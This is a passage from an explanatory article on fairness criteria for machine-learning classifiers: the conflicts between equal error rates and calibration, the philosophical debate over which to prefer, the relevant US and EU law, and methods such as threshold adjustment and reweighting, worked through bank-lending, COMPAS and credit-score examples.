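If p differs between the groups, this equation can hold for both only when x = 0 and y = 1. Every negative then scores 0 and every positive scores 1, which is perfect prediction.

*On Fairness and Calibration* (Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues, 2017) plots this equation with x, a generalised false positive rate, on the horizontal axis and 1 − y, a generalised false negative rate, on the vertical axis. All calibrated scores for a group lie on a straight line from the origin with slope (1 − p)/p. Two groups with different base rates therefore have different lines, which meet only at the origin, where prediction is perfect. In the bank example, group 0 has a base rate of 60% and is at (0.50, 0.33), while group 1 has a base rate of 48% and is at (0.43, 0.47).

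When groups have equal base rates, a score can meet all three conditions, but not every score does. A bank can meet them by giving every applicant the shared base rate as a score, but that score would not help it predict who will repay. A more informative score may fail to meet them. For example, group 0 and the group with sharper data both have a base rate of 60% but different error rates.

McNamara (2019), in *Equalized Odds Implies Partially Equalized Outcomes Under Realistic Assumptions*, offers a more intuitive way to see the conflict. A group's rate of positive predictions is p × TPR + (1 − p) × FPR. If the TPR and FPR are the same in both groups, subtracting one group's rate from the other's gives:

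gap in positive predictions = (TPR − FPR) × gap in base rates

The model in the bank's first table satisfied separation. For that model, the formula gives a gap of (0.9 − 0.2) × 30, or 21 points, which matches the approval rates of 76% and 55%. Any imperfect classifier that satisfies separation and does better than chance will understate the difference in base rates between the groups. A calibrated score does not, because its average in each group equals that group's base rate. The formula also shows why separation conflicts with independence, which requires equal approval rates.

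#### Keeping one error rate equal

Pleiss and colleagues also find that a calibrated score can equalise one of the two generalised error rates across groups, or a weighted sum of them, but not both rates. To do this, the designer makes the score less informative for the group with the lower error rate, replacing the scores of some randomly chosen members with the group's base rate. They prove that no other calibrated method does better.

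Even that can be impossible. In the bank example, repayers' scores average 0.67 in group 0 and 0.53 in group 1. To equalise these averages, the bank would have to give some members of group 0 the group's base rate, 0.6, as their score. But if it gave everyone in group 0 that score, repayers there would still average 0.6, which is above 0.53.

Suppose that better data raised the average score of group 1's repayers to 0.64. The bank could raise the average for group 0's repayers to match by giving a random 40% of group 0 a score of 0.6. But the defaulters' averages, originally 0.50 in group 0 and 0.43 in group 1, would now be much further apart, at 0.54 and 0.33. Pleiss and colleagues expect most practitioners to object to withholding predictions by coin toss, especially in health care and criminal justice. They suggest that it may be better to choose either calibration or equal error rates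 than to pursue a weakened version of both.

#### Calibrated scores and yes/no decisions

These theorems show that a single score, or a single set of decisions, cannot satisfy both criteria. Barocas and colleagues note that their proof does not cover a calibrated score whose thresholded decisions satisfy separation, and such a score is possible. Suppose that the bank in the first table scored each applicant by the repayment rate among members of the same group who received the same decision. The score would be calibrated within groups. Because that rate is above 50% for everyone approved and below 50% for everyone refused, a threshold of 50% would reproduce the table, with its equal error rates. The decisions would still violate sufficiency, because an approval means a 95% chance of repayment in one group and 82% in the other.

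Such cases require the two distributions of risk to line up in a particular way, which ordinary machine learning is not designed to produce. It does tend to produce calibrated scores. Barocas and colleagues trained a standard model, a random forest, to predict income from US census data for California, Texas and Florida. Without any fairness constraint, the scores were close to calibrated for white, Black and Asian people and for men and women. This generally happens when group membership can be predicted from the data. Developers who aim only for accuracy are therefore likely to end up near sufficiency, and so to miss separation when base rates differ.

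### Nearly equal instead of equal

In practice, error rates need only be roughly equal, so it matters how much a small tolerance helps. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if a score approximately meets all three of their conditions, the data must come close to allowing perfect prediction or to having equal base rates. As the tolerance shrinks to zero, so does the permitted distance from one of these two cases. But their result does not rule out a useful compromise at a moderate tolerance.

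The table below uses Chouldechova's identity to show what a compromise looks like. In each row, both groups have the same FPR and FNR, so separation holds exactly, and the last column shows how far apart their PPVs are.

| FPR and FNR, both groups | Base rates | PPV, group 0 | PPV, group 1 | PPV gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 35% | 50% and 40% | 65% | 55% | 10 points |
| 20% | 50% and 40% | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
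| 10% | 50% and 40% | 90% | 86% | 4 points |
| 5% | 50% and 40% | 95% | 93% | 2 points |
| 35% | 50% and 45% | 65% | 60% | 5 points |

If the PPV gap can be at most five points, a classifier that makes each error 10% of the time passes, but one that makes each error 20% of the time passes only if the base rates are closer together. A designer can also narrow the gap by letting the error rates differ between the groups. In the top row, a difference of five points in both the FPR and the FNR reduces the PPV gap from 10 points to 8. COMPAS is a hard case because it was wrong about roughly a third of defendants and the base rates were 12 points apart. A version with both error rates at 35% in each group would have had a PPV of 66% for Black defendants and 54% for white defendants.

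Bell, Bynum and Drushchak (2023) show analytically in *The Possibility of Fairness* that a large set of models can satisfy seemingly incompatible criteria if the requirements are relaxed slightly, to reflect how practitioners think about fairness. They conclude that satisfying several fairness measures for several groups at once is much more achievable than researchers had believed. This is consistent with Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem, because a fixed tolerance can be easy to meet when the classifier is accurate or the groups' base rates are close. Whether the criteria can be met together in a particular case depends on the classifier's accuracy, the difference in base rates and how large a gap people will accept, even before accounting for sampling noise in the estimates.

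Benger and Ligett, in *Mapping the Tradeoffs and Limitations of Algorithmic Fairness*, study the general tradeoff between separation and sufficiency by working out the smallest possible departure from sufficiency for each level of departure from separation. They measure departure from separation by how much group membership reveals about the score once the true outcome is known, and departure from sufficiency by how much group membership reveals about the outcome once the score is known. Each measure is zero when its criterion holds exactly.

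If the data already contain everything that group membership could reveal about the outcome, these best combinations form a convex curve. This means that a developer who starts from a perfectly calibrated score may be able to improve separation a good deal by giving up a little calibration, although each further improvement costs more. The result has limits as practical advice:

- The curve does not take accuracy into account, and one way to reach perfect separation is to give everyone the same score.
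- The measures are averages over the population, so a small group can fare badly without affecting them much.
- Its shape guarantees diminishing returns, but how much a developer gains from the first small step depends on the data.

Sufficiency itself may be impossible if the data leave out information about group membership. Benger and Ligett prove that no score can satisfy it when the features reveal less about a person's group than the outcome does. Deleting race and everything correlated with it from a dataset can therefore rule out a score for which people with the same score have the same outcome rate, whatever their race.

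They also give an example where separation and sufficiency both hold exactly, although the groups differ and prediction is imperfect. Each person tosses a coin three times. Group 0 uses a fair coin, and group 1 uses a coin that lands heads a quarter of the time. The outcome to predict is the exact sequence of heads and tails, and the predictor gives only the number of heads.

Separation holds because the sequence determines the number of heads, so group membership gives no information about that number once the sequence is known. Sufficiency holds because all sequences with the same number of heads are equally likely, whichever coin produced them. But the example relies on an outcome with eight possible values. When the outcome is yes or no and base rates differ, only perfect prediction satisfies both criteria.

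For yes/no decisions, *Fair Decisions from Calibrated Scores* (Benger and Ligett, 2026) gives an algorithm that satisfies sufficiency exactly and comes as close to separation as sufficiency allows. Applying a single threshold usually violates sufficiency, even when the scores are perfectly calibrated. The algorithm instead uses a different rule for each group and makes some decisions at random. It is often nearly as accurate as the most accurate classifier that satisfies sufficiency without regard to separation. Its error rates still differ between groups with different base rates.

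## Is equality of error rates the right thing to ask for?

When base rates differ, a designer usually has to choose between equal error rates and sufficiency. Philosophers, lawyers and computer scientists mostly accept the arithmetic behind this, but they disagree about which of the two is worth having. Their dispute is about what a gap in error rates shows about how an institution treats people.

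### Who bears the cost of poor prediction

Hardt and colleagues argue that separation shifts the burden of poor prediction from the disadvantaged group to the decision maker. In the invented bank, group 0 has the same base rate as the group with better data, but a single threshold rejects more of its repayers because the bank has worse data on them. If the bank must satisfy separation, it can do no better in any group than in the one it predicts worst, so it loses money until it collects better data on group 0. A model that works well only for the majority fails the criterion, even if its average accuracy is high.

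The incentive helps group 0 only if better data exist and the bank looks for them. Until then, the cheapest way for this bank to satisfy separation is to make worse decisions about the other group. Out of every 100 applicants in that group, it would refuse 20 repayers instead of 15 and approve 10 defaulters instead of 5. This would harm both those applicants and the bank without helping anyone in group 0.

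### When both errors hurt the applicant

Kozodoi and colleagues favour separation for lending, where a wrong refusal and a wrong approval both hurt the applicant. They reject independence because approving equal shares of every group would leave more members of a group with more defaulters in debt. They reject sufficiency because it allows a lender to turn away far more people who would repay in one group than in another, and because ordinary machine learning tends to produce it anyway. They add that separation would be the wrong criterion for decisions such as college admission, where every applicant wants the same outcome.

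This argument shows that a lender should take both errors into account, but not that it should equalise their rates across groups. A lender already weighs the errors against each other when it sets a threshold, and the definition of separation does not include the cost of either error. Equalising a rate can even add to the harm that Kozodoi and colleagues want to avoid. Suppose the bank with two levels of risk wants to refuse the same share of repayers in group 1 as in group 0. It has to approve 40 more people in group 1, each with a 40% chance of repaying, and 24 of them default. Sharad Goel warns more generally, in a talk abstract posted in *Measuring Fraud and Fairness*, that requirements for equal error rates can "perversely, harm the very groups they were designed to protect".

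Loi, Herlitz and Heidari (2019), in *Fair Equality of Chances for Prediction-based Decisions*, offer a more general way to match the criterion to the setting. They hold that people who are equal in whatever justifies unequal results should have the same prospects of benefit or harm, whatever their group. A conference poster on the principle, *Fair Equality of Chances*, shows that it can lead to either criterion:

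- If the true outcome justifies the result and the decision is the benefit, the principle requires separation. Repayers should have the same chance of a loan in every group, and so should defaulters.
- If the decision justifies the result and the true outcome is the benefit, the principle requires sufficiency. Patients whom a hospital selects for an operation, for example, should have the same chance of recovery in every group.

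Separation also takes the recorded outcome for granted. *Relative notions of fairness*, a chapter of the textbook by Barocas and colleagues, gives the example of an employer who wants to hire people who will accept low pay. The employer could satisfy separation by identifying such people with equal error rates in every group. In *Fairness and Machine Fairness*, Castro, O'Brien and Schwan discuss a more demanding ideal, substantive equality of opportunity, which also requires that everyone has had enough opportunity to develop the qualifications. Equal error rates cannot show whether this requirement is met, because they are measured after some people have become qualified and others have not.

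### Belief and action

Hellman (2020), in *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that sufficiency concerns what to believe about a person, while questions of fairness usually concern what to do. In one of Hellman's examples, a family finds a live bat in a house with a baby. The doctor thinks it very unlikely that the baby has rabies but treats her anyway, because untreated rabies is fatal. Similarly, a juror who is 75% sure that a man threw a punch should acquit him in a criminal trial but find him liable in a civil one. In both cases the right action depends on how bad each possible mistake would be.

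On this view, a fair decision maker weighs the two errors against each other in the same way for every group, so Hellman looks at the ratio of false positives to false negatives. COMPAS made 805 false positives and 532 false negatives among Black defendants, a ratio of about 1.5, and 349 and 461 among white defendants, a ratio of about 0.8. It looks as though a mistaken "high risk" label was given less weight when the defendant was Black.

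But the ratio also depends on base rates, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out. The invented bank applies one threshold to everyone, so it weighs the errors the same way for both groups. Yet it wrongly approves 10 people and wrongly refuses 20 in group 0, while it wrongly approves 4 and wrongly refuses 32 in group 1. Hellman therefore treats unequal ratios as a reason to suspect unfairness, not as unfairness in themselves. They may indicate that the data reflect past bias or that the tool compounds an earlier injustice.

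Hellman's preferred remedy is a more accurate model, even if that means using race as an input. Housing instability, for example, might predict reoffending better for white people than for Black people, and a model that took race into account could count it only where it is informative.

Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, dispute the division between belief and action. They describe a recommendation system whose scores mean different things for two groups, which leaves one group worse off on average, so calibration can matter for action too. In their other example, the scores are also uncalibrated, but neither group is worse off, because the error rates are equal. They conclude that a single example cannot establish a general requirement, whichever criterion it favours.

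### The case for a common threshold

Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, argues that we can learn nothing about fairness from equal false positive rates or equal false negative rates. Any decision based on a prediction exposes people to the risk of a mistake, and a fair procedure sets its threshold to give each person's interests their proper weight. Suppose a correct decision is worth 0, needlessly detaining a defendant is worth −4, and releasing one who then reoffends is worth −1. Detention is then better only when the chance of reoffending is above 4/(4 + 1), or 80%. If these values are the same in every group, the threshold should be too.

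Long uses this framework to explain why miscalibration is unfair. If a score of 8 meant an 80% chance of rearrest for white defendants but only 60% for Black defendants, a judge who detained everyone with an 8 would be wrong about 20% of the white defendants with that score and 40% of the Black defendants. This has the same effect as setting a lower threshold for Black defendants.

Equal false positive rates, in contrast, usually require different thresholds for people who pose the same risk. Long accepts that different thresholds may be right if detention does more damage to Black defendants and their communities, but the justification would then be the damage, not the base rates. The requirement also looks odd when the prediction brings a benefit. If officials used COMPAS to give cash to people at high risk of rearrest, equalising the false positive rates would require a much higher threshold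 for Black defendants.

Long's main illustration is a fallible teacher who marks papers for two sections of a course. In section 1, 20 papers deserve an A and 10 deserve a B, and in section 2 the numbers are reversed. The teacher gives 10 Bs in section 1, of which 2 are wrong, and 20 Bs in section 2, of which 4 are wrong, so 80% of the Bs are correct in both sections. But 10% of the papers that deserve an A get a B in section 1, compared with 40% in section 2. A student in section 2 who deserved an A but got a B complains that he was four times as likely to get the wrong grade as he would have been in section 1. Long thinks the student clearly has no complaint about how the teacher treated his section.

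This example is weaker than it looks, because only the Bs are equally reliable in both sections. Of the papers that get an A, 18 out of 20 deserve it in section 1 but only 6 out of 10 in section 2, so the marking violates sufficiency as well as separation. Papers that deserve a B get one 80% of the time in both sections, but papers that deserve an A get one 90% of the time in section 1 and 60% in section 2. The student can reasonably ask why the teacher was so much worse at recognising good papers in his section.

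Long also overstates the statistics by claiming that the group with the higher base rate must have the higher false positive rate when the score is calibrated and there is one threshold. Suppose that, in the bank's group with sharper data, 55% of people instead of 50% had a 90% chance of repaying. That group's base rate would be 63%, above group 0's 60%, but its false positive rate would be 15%, below group 0's 25%.

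The argument about thresholds still holds after both corrections. But a calibrated score and a common threshold do not guarantee fairness, as Long acknowledges. Suppose the bank ignored everything it knew about individuals in group 1 and gave each of them the group's base rate, 0.48, as a score. The score would still be calibrated, and the bank would refuse the entire group. Checking calibration would not reveal this, but checking error rates would, because the false negative rate would be 100% in group 1 and 33% in group 0.

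Something similar can happen when nobody discards any data. People in disadvantaged groups often have fewer of the features that predict good outcomes, so a reliable borrower from a poor neighbourhood finds it hard to show that she is reliable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Grant, a philosopher who defends a revised form of separation as a requirement of fairness, calls this "evidentiary unfairness". The bank's repayers in group 1 are in this position because most of them have the low score. Long measures a person's risk of suffering a mistake by the evidence about her, whereas defenders of separation measure it by what is true of her, such as whether she would repay.

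Long's side also argues that a gap in error rates can close without anyone being better off. Suppose that the police in Broward County had arrested another 1,000 Black people for trivial offences, and that all of them had low scores and did not reoffend. The false positive rate for Black defendants would have fallen from 45% to 29%, close to the white rate of 23%, even though COMPAS scored everyone else as before.

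### People with coins

Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, argues that separation can fail in a perfectly fair procedure even when base rates are equal. In the paper's example, each person is randomly given a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm uses the number on the label as the person's score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5. No other method could be expected to predict as well, and the algorithm ignores which room the person is in.

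Hedden then supposes that the coins land heads exactly as often as their labels indicate, and that they happen to be divided between the rooms as follows:

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Coins | 12 labelled 0.75, 8 labelled 0.125 | 10 labelled 0.6, 10 labelled 0.4 |
| Heads, among those predicted heads | 9 of 12 | 6 of 10 |
| Heads, among those predicted tails | 1 of 8 | 4 of 10 |
| Base rate | 50% | 50% |
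| FPR | 30% | 40% |
| FNR | 10% | 40% |
| Wrong predictions | 4 of 20 | 8 of 20 |

Both error rates are higher in room B because its coins are closer to fair and so harder to predict (another case of infra-marginality). The case also violates the other statistical criteria that Hedden examines, including independence and the yes/no version of sufficiency, except for calibration within groups, which cannot fail here. Hedden concludes that none of these criteria, except possibly calibration, is necessary for fairness.

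Hedden's example works as a counterexample to a universal rule, because one case is enough to refute such a rule. We can conclude less from it about race or sex, because chance decides who goes into which room, so everyone faces the same prospects before the draw. Hedden acknowledges that race, unlike a room, is a basis of historical oppression and affects people's features. He also allows that unequal error rates may be some evidence of unfairness, for example that an algorithm relies on group membership or on proxies for it. Hertweck (2023), in *People are not coins*, summarises a reply written with Viganò, Heitz and Loi, which argues that morally distinct types of prediction need different fairness constraints.

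The revised form of separation that Grant defends avoids the counterexample because it defines errors by whether people are qualified when the decision is made, not by what happens afterwards. If being qualified means holding a coin that is more likely than not to land heads, the algorithm classifies everyone correctly and both error rates are zero in both rooms. But auditors can rarely observe such a trait. They can find out whether a defendant reoffended, but not how likely he was, at the time of the hearing, to reoffend.

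Given his distinction between predictions and decisions, Hedden suggests that if a fair prediction leads to unjust results, it may be better to leave the algorithm alone and change something else, such as the thresholds for denying bail or the tax system. An institution cannot determine from unequal error rates which of these to change.

### Two explanations for the same figures

Hardt and colleagues give an even more general reason for caution, which applies to their own criterion. They describe two imaginary worlds for which a fairness test must produce the same result, although most people would judge them differently. In both worlds, the two groups of applicants are the same size, and 88% of group 1 repay, compared with 12% of group 0.

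In the first world, a bank knows each applicant's financial record, which depends on whether she is a repayer but is otherwise unrelated to her group. It also knows something that reveals her group, such as the language she speaks at home. The most accurate score adds a point to the financial record for members of group 1 and subtracts a point for members of group 0, which looks like profiling. The financial record alone satisfies separation and seems the fairer score.

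In the second world, the chance of repaying depends only on income, and group 1 tends to have higher incomes. The most accurate score is income itself. Using it does not seem discriminatory, but it violates separation. To satisfy separation, the bank has to subtract a point from the income of everyone in group 1 and add a point for everyone in group 0.

Suppose two applicants, one from each group, both have an accurate score of 1 and so an 88% chance of repaying. The score that satisfies separation gives the applicant from group 0 a 2 and the applicant from group 1 a 0. In the profiling world, these scores are their financial records, so the applicant from group 0 needed a much better record to get the same accurate score. In the income world, the two have the same income, and separation requires the bank to treat them differently.

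Hardt and colleagues choose the probabilities so that the group, the outcome and both scores have the same joint distribution in the two worlds. No test that uses only these quantities can tell the worlds apart. An auditor who also saw the features would still need to know what they meant or how they came about, because the numbers fit both worlds.

The result is just as awkward for supporters of calibration. The accurate score satisfies sufficiency in both worlds, so the bank that profiles its applicants would pass a test of sufficiency. Hedden suggests that fairness may also require an algorithm to ignore group membership, but this requirement can conflict with calibration. If the coins had no labels, and everyone knew only that room A's coins land heads 10% of the time and room B's 30%, calibrated scores would have to depend on the room. In that case Hedden would be inclined to drop the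 ban on using group membership.

In practice an auditor often does know the difference between income and the language someone speaks at home. A gap in error rates then gives her a reason to find out which features produce it and whether the institution can justify using them.

### What the law asks for

The best-known legal rules on automated decisions in the United States and the European Union do not require equal error rates. US employment law usually compares selection rates. Under the four-fifths rule, from federal guidelines of 1978, a group's selection rate raises concern if it is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group. This rule comes from employment law, not from US credit law, where Kozodoi and colleagues place it.

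Raghavan and Kim (2024), in *Limitations of the "Four-Fifths Rule" and Statistical Parity Tests for Measuring Fairness*, warn that the four-fifths rule is not a legal rule for establishing discrimination, and that it can flag harmless practices and miss harmful ones. The bank's model with equal error rates approves 55% of group 1 and 76% of group 0, a ratio of 0.72, which is below the four-fifths mark. The model with equal approval rates passes, although its error rates are very unequal.

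Selection rates matter in the US because of disparate impact, the doctrine that a neutral practice can be unlawful if it disadvantages a protected group without sufficient justification. *The Arity of Disparity*, an article on fair lending, argues that the law should pursue both equal outcomes and equal validity, even though improving one often worsens the other. It tries to reduce this conflict through the requirement to consider less discriminatory alternatives, which means searching for a model that serves the lender's purpose with a smaller disparity. In April 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to deprioritise enforcement of the disparate impact doctrine.

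New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated tools in hiring or promotion to obtain a bias audit every year and publish a summary. The auditor compares selection rates or, for tools that produce scores, the share of each group that scores above the median. The law sets no pass mark and does not require error rates. Employers could rarely calculate them, because they never learn how rejected applicants would have performed.

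The EU's AI Act classifies systems for hiring and for assessing people's creditworthiness as high-risk. Its duties for providers of such systems, which do not apply yet, include checking training data for biases that could lead to discrimination and documenting accuracy for the groups on which the system will be used. A provider may therefore have to report that its model is less accurate for one group, but the Act does not specify a fairness measure or how large a gap is acceptable.

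## How can a classifier be made to satisfy separation, and what does it cost?

An institution that wants equal error rates can change the training data, the training procedure, or the rule that turns a trained model's scores into decisions. Changing the decision rule is simplest. Hardt and colleagues published a method for doing this in the same paper as the criterion, and researchers still use that method as the baseline for newer ones.

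### Adjusting a finished score

The method does not change the model. It needs only the distribution of scores among repayers and among defaulters in each group, so a bank can apply it even to scores bought from another company.

Suppose the invented bank, whose applicants each have either an 80% or a 40% chance of repaying, now has 700 applicants in each group. In group 0, 350 people score 0.8, and in group 1 only 140 do. If the bank approves only the applicants who score 0.8, its FPR is 1/4 and its TPR is 2/3 in group 0, compared with 1/13 and 1/3 in group 1.

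The first step is to find every pair of rates that the bank could achieve in each group. Approving only high scorers gives one pair, refusing everyone gives (0, 0), and approving everyone gives (1, 1). The bank can also choose between these rules at random for each applicant. For example, approving a random half of the high scorers halves both rates. Choosing at random makes every point in the triangle between the three pairs achievable. The triangle's corners are (0, 0), (1/4, 2/3) and (1, 1) for group 0, and the middle corner is (1/13, 1/3) for group 1. If a score has many values, the achievable region lies between the diagonal and the ROC curve, with straight lines bridging any dents in the curve.

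Separation requires both groups to be at the same point, so that point must lie where the two triangles overlap. The upper edge of the overlap follows group 0's triangle from (0, 0) to (1/7, 8/21), where the triangles' edges cross, and then group 1's triangle to (1, 1).

The bank now looks for the point on this edge that costs it least, assuming that a wrong refusal and a wrong approval cost the same. There are 756 repayers and 644 defaulters in total. Between (0, 0) and the crossing, the TPR rises by 8/3 percentage points for each percentage point of FPR, so the bank approves about 20 more repayers for every 6 or so additional defaulters. Beyond the crossing, it approves only about 5 more repayers for the same number of defaulters. Its cost is therefore lowest at the crossing, where the FPR is 14% and the TPR is 38%.

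Finally, the bank sets approval probabilities that reach this point in each group. In group 0, the point is four sevenths of the way from "refuse everyone" to "approve high scorers", so the bank approves each high scorer with probability 4/7. In group 1, it is one fourteenth of the way from "approve high scorers" to "approve everyone", so the bank approves every high scorer and each low scorer with probability 1/14.

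| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Approved, among those who score 0.8 | 200 of 350 | 140 of 140 |
| Approved, among those who score 0.4 | 0 of 350 | 40 of 560 |
| Approved, among repayers | 160 of 420 (38%) | 128 of 336 (38%) |
| Approved, among defaulters | 40 of 280 (14%) | 52 of 364 (14%) |

The error rates are now equal, but the bank makes 560 wrong decisions instead of 462. The number of repayers who are refused falls only slightly in group 1, from 224 to 208, and rises from 140 to 260 in group 0. The cost can be even greater if defaults are expensive. A bank that loses 3.5 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan would normally lend to high scorers, but under separation it would do best to refuse everyone.

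The same procedure works for a score with many values. The bank sets two thresholds for each group, approves everyone above the higher one, refuses everyone below the lower one, and draws lots for the people in between. If a group's ROC curve passes through the common point, that group needs only one threshold.

At any given FPR, the common TPR cannot be higher than the lowest TPR on any group's curve. At an FPR of 25%, the bank could reach a TPR of 67% in group 0 but only 46% in group 1, so the common TPR can be at most 46%. Hardt and colleagues describe the best attainable curve under separation as the pointwise minimum of the groups' curves. When one group's curve is below another's everywhere, as with group 0 and the group with sharper data, the bank adjusts only its decisions for the group it predicts better.

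Hardt and colleagues prove that if a score is the best possible prediction from the applicant's features and group, no other method of satisfying separation can do better than adjusting that score. They also prove that a nearly ideal score gives a nearly ideal result. Suppose that, within each group and outcome, the share of people above any threshold is within one percentage point of the ideal score's share. If losses range from 0 to 1, the adjusted classifier's expected loss is at most 0.028 above the lowest that separation allows. Hardt and colleagues nevertheless recommend adjusting a score only when the institution cannot get better features or more data.

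### What separation cost on US credit scores

Hardt and colleagues tested their method on 301,536 TransUnion credit scores from 2003, which the Federal Reserve had studied for a report to Congress. The scores run from 300 to 850, and the borrowers are Asian, Black, Hispanic or non-Hispanic white. Anyone who fell at least 90 days behind on any debt in the following 18 to 24 months counted as a defaulter.

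Lenders commonly required a score of 620 for their best loans, which corresponded to a default rate of 18%. Hardt and colleagues therefore assumed a lender that breaks even at that rate, so approving someone who would default costs it about 4.6 times as much as refusing someone who would repay. They calculated the most profitable thresholds under five policies.

| Policy | Share of the maximum profit |
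|---|---|
| Most profitable threshold for each group | 100% |
| One threshold for everyone | 99.3% |
| Equal opportunity | 92.8% |
| Equalised odds | 80.2% |
| Demographic parity | 69.8% |

Equalised odds cost the lender nearly three times as much as equal opportunity. Equal opportunity lets the FPRs differ, so the lender can use its more accurate predictions about white borrowers to turn away more of the white defaulters. Equalised odds prevents this by requiring equal FPRs. The worst-predicted group limits the common error rates regardless of its size, so equalised odds can be very expensive even when only a small group has poor data.

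The exact percentages depend on the setting. Hardt and colleagues counted default on any account because a higher default rate makes the difference between the two criteria easier to see. The default rate on a new loan at a score of 620 was only about 2%.

### Building the requirement into training

A developer can also train the model to have equal error rates. Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018), in *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, do this by training an ordinary classifier repeatedly on reweighted data. After each round, their algorithm compares each group's error rates with the overall rates and raises the penalty on whichever gaps are too large. It then converts the penalties into new costs for each training example, which the next classifier minimises.

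For example, suppose the bank's classifier refuses too many repayers in group 1. The algorithm might raise the weight on each of group 1's 336 repayers from 1 to 1.2. It would then lower the weight on each of group 0's 420 repayers to 0.84 to keep the total weight on repayers the same. The next classifier is trained with a larger penalty for refusing repayers in group 1.

The result is a randomised classifier that draws from the classifiers trained in all the rounds. A developer who wants a single classifier can instead try a grid of weights and pick the best result, but this is practical only when there are few groups. The grid for equalised odds has two dimensions with two groups and six with four groups.

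Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, including the COMPAS data and US census records on income. On most of them, it greatly reduced the gaps in error rates with little loss of accuracy. It generally matched or beat the alternatives. Adjusting a score after training also removed the gaps, but sometimes led to more errors overall.

#### An adversary that guesses the group

Zhang, Lemoine and Mitchell (2018), in *Mitigating Unwanted Biases with Adversarial Learning*, train two models against each other. The predictor estimates the outcome, and the adversary tries to infer the person's group from the prediction and the true outcome. If separation holds, the adversary can infer the group no better with the prediction than from the true outcome alone.

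Each training step adjusts the predictor to improve its predictions, but removes any part of the adjustment that would help the adversary. It also adds an adjustment that makes the adversary's task harder. Zhang and colleagues tested this on the census income data, where the task is to predict whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

| | Women, before | Men, before | Women, after | Men, after |
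|---|---|---|---|---|
| FPR | 2.5% | 9.2% | 6.5% | 7.0% |
| FNR | 44.9% | 36.7% | 44.6% | 43.5% |

Accuracy fell only from 86.0% to 84.5%, and the remaining differences were not statistically significant. But the false negative rates became equal almost entirely because the model got worse for men. It missed 222 more high-earning men than before and only two fewer high-earning women.

Zhang and colleagues found adversarial training "hard to get right and often touchy". Without special measures, their models tended to be closer to demographic parity than to equalised odds. They prove that the method achieves separation if the classifier and the adversary both converge and the adversary is strong enough. However, their proof that training converges to a fair model relies on conditions that neural networks usually do not meet.

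*Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018) applies the same idea to a model's internal representation of its inputs. It proves that, for any yes/no classifier that uses the representation, the sum of the FPR and FNR gaps is at most the best possible adversary's score. The limit does not hold for a weaker adversary, so one adversary's failure does not show that the gaps are small.

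Newer methods avoid adversarial training. *Deep Fair Learning* (Shi, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) penalises distance covariance, a statistic that is zero only when two quantities are independent. The method calculates it between the group and the model's internal representation, separately for each true outcome. In tests on tables, text and images, the method ranked first or second in 30 of 48 comparisons of accuracy and fairness. Most of the improvement remained when a new classifier was trained on the same representation.

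#### Reweighting once

*FairBalance* (Yu, Chakraborty and Menzies, 2021) weights the training examples so that positives and negatives have equal total weight within each group, then trains a model in the usual way. On eight datasets this reduced violations of equalised odds more than other methods of preparing the data, with little loss of accuracy.

The mathematical guarantee is much weaker than separation. A logistic regression that includes group membership as an input gives each group an average score equal to its base rate, which the weighting has set to one half. The average score among positives and the average among negatives therefore add up to 1 in every group. Averages of 0.7 and 0.3 in one group and 0.9 and 0.1 in another meet this condition, even though the model distinguishes positives from negatives much better in the second group. The guarantee also covers only the training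 data. Amsterdam also reweighted its data, though to equalise a different measure, and the gap reversed in the live trial.

### Comparing the methods

Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, found that training-time methods rarely achieve more than adjusting a score. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mostly from the US census, using five fairness methods and four standard kinds of model. In every case, adjusting the most accurate model gave results at least as good as any other model's, within the margin of error, whatever gap in error rates they allowed.

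Cruz and Hardt attribute earlier findings to unfair comparisons. When researchers adjusted a model's scores, they usually made the error rates exactly equal, but they allowed other methods a small gap, which makes it easier to be accurate. The methods also started from different underlying models. To correct for this, Cruz and Hardt took each model trained for fairness and chose new thresholds for each group to make it as accurate as possible. This showed how good the model's underlying score was and let them compare all the models at the same permitted gap.

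Fairness training sometimes improved the underlying score. On three of the five main census datasets, the most accurate model after this step was one trained with a fairness method, possibly because these methods use more computing power. Agarwal and colleagues' method took about ten times as long to train as the standard model. The experiments covered only tabular data, so the result may not hold for images or text. The result also depends on the institution being allowed to set a different threshold for each group.

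### When the institution may not use the group

All of these methods need data on people's groups when developers train or tune the classifier, but they differ in what they need when it makes decisions.

| Method | Group needed at decision time? | Decisions by lot? |
|---|---|---|
| Adjusted score (Hardt and colleagues) | Yes | Usually |
| Repeated reweighting (Agarwal and colleagues) | No | Yes, unless the developer uses the grid |
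| Adversary (Zhang and colleagues) | No | No |
| Distance covariance (Shi and colleagues) | No | No |
| Balanced training data (Yu and colleagues) | Yes, in the published version | No |

The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race or sex, and a lender that set a higher threshold for one race would be treating applicants differently because of race. A lender that does not know its past customers' race cannot use any of the methods in the table, a problem that Agarwal and colleagues left open.

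Separation can also lead to more wrong decisions when the classifier can't use the group. If the invented bank has only the scores, it must give people with the same score the same chance of a loan, whatever their group. The error rates are then equal between the groups only if high and low scorers also have the same chance, so the bank has to ignore the score. Its best option is to approve everyone, which leads to 644 wrong decisions, compared with 560 when it can use the group.

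Real data usually contain other features correlated with the group, and a model can use them in its place. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) gives an example in which a model trained for fairness applied different thresholds to the two groups without ever seeing which group anyone belonged to. Removing the group from the inputs therefore does not guarantee that a model treats people alike when they have the same chance of repaying. A lender may comply with a rule against using race as an input and still produce the pattern of decisions the rule was meant to prevent.

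### Objections to deciding by lot

Adjusting a score to satisfy separation usually means deciding some cases at random. In the invented bank example, the bank refuses three in seven of the group 0 members who have an 80% chance of repaying, and approves one in fourteen of the group 1 members who have a 40% chance. If an applicant refused this way asked why, the bank would have to tell her that the choice was random.

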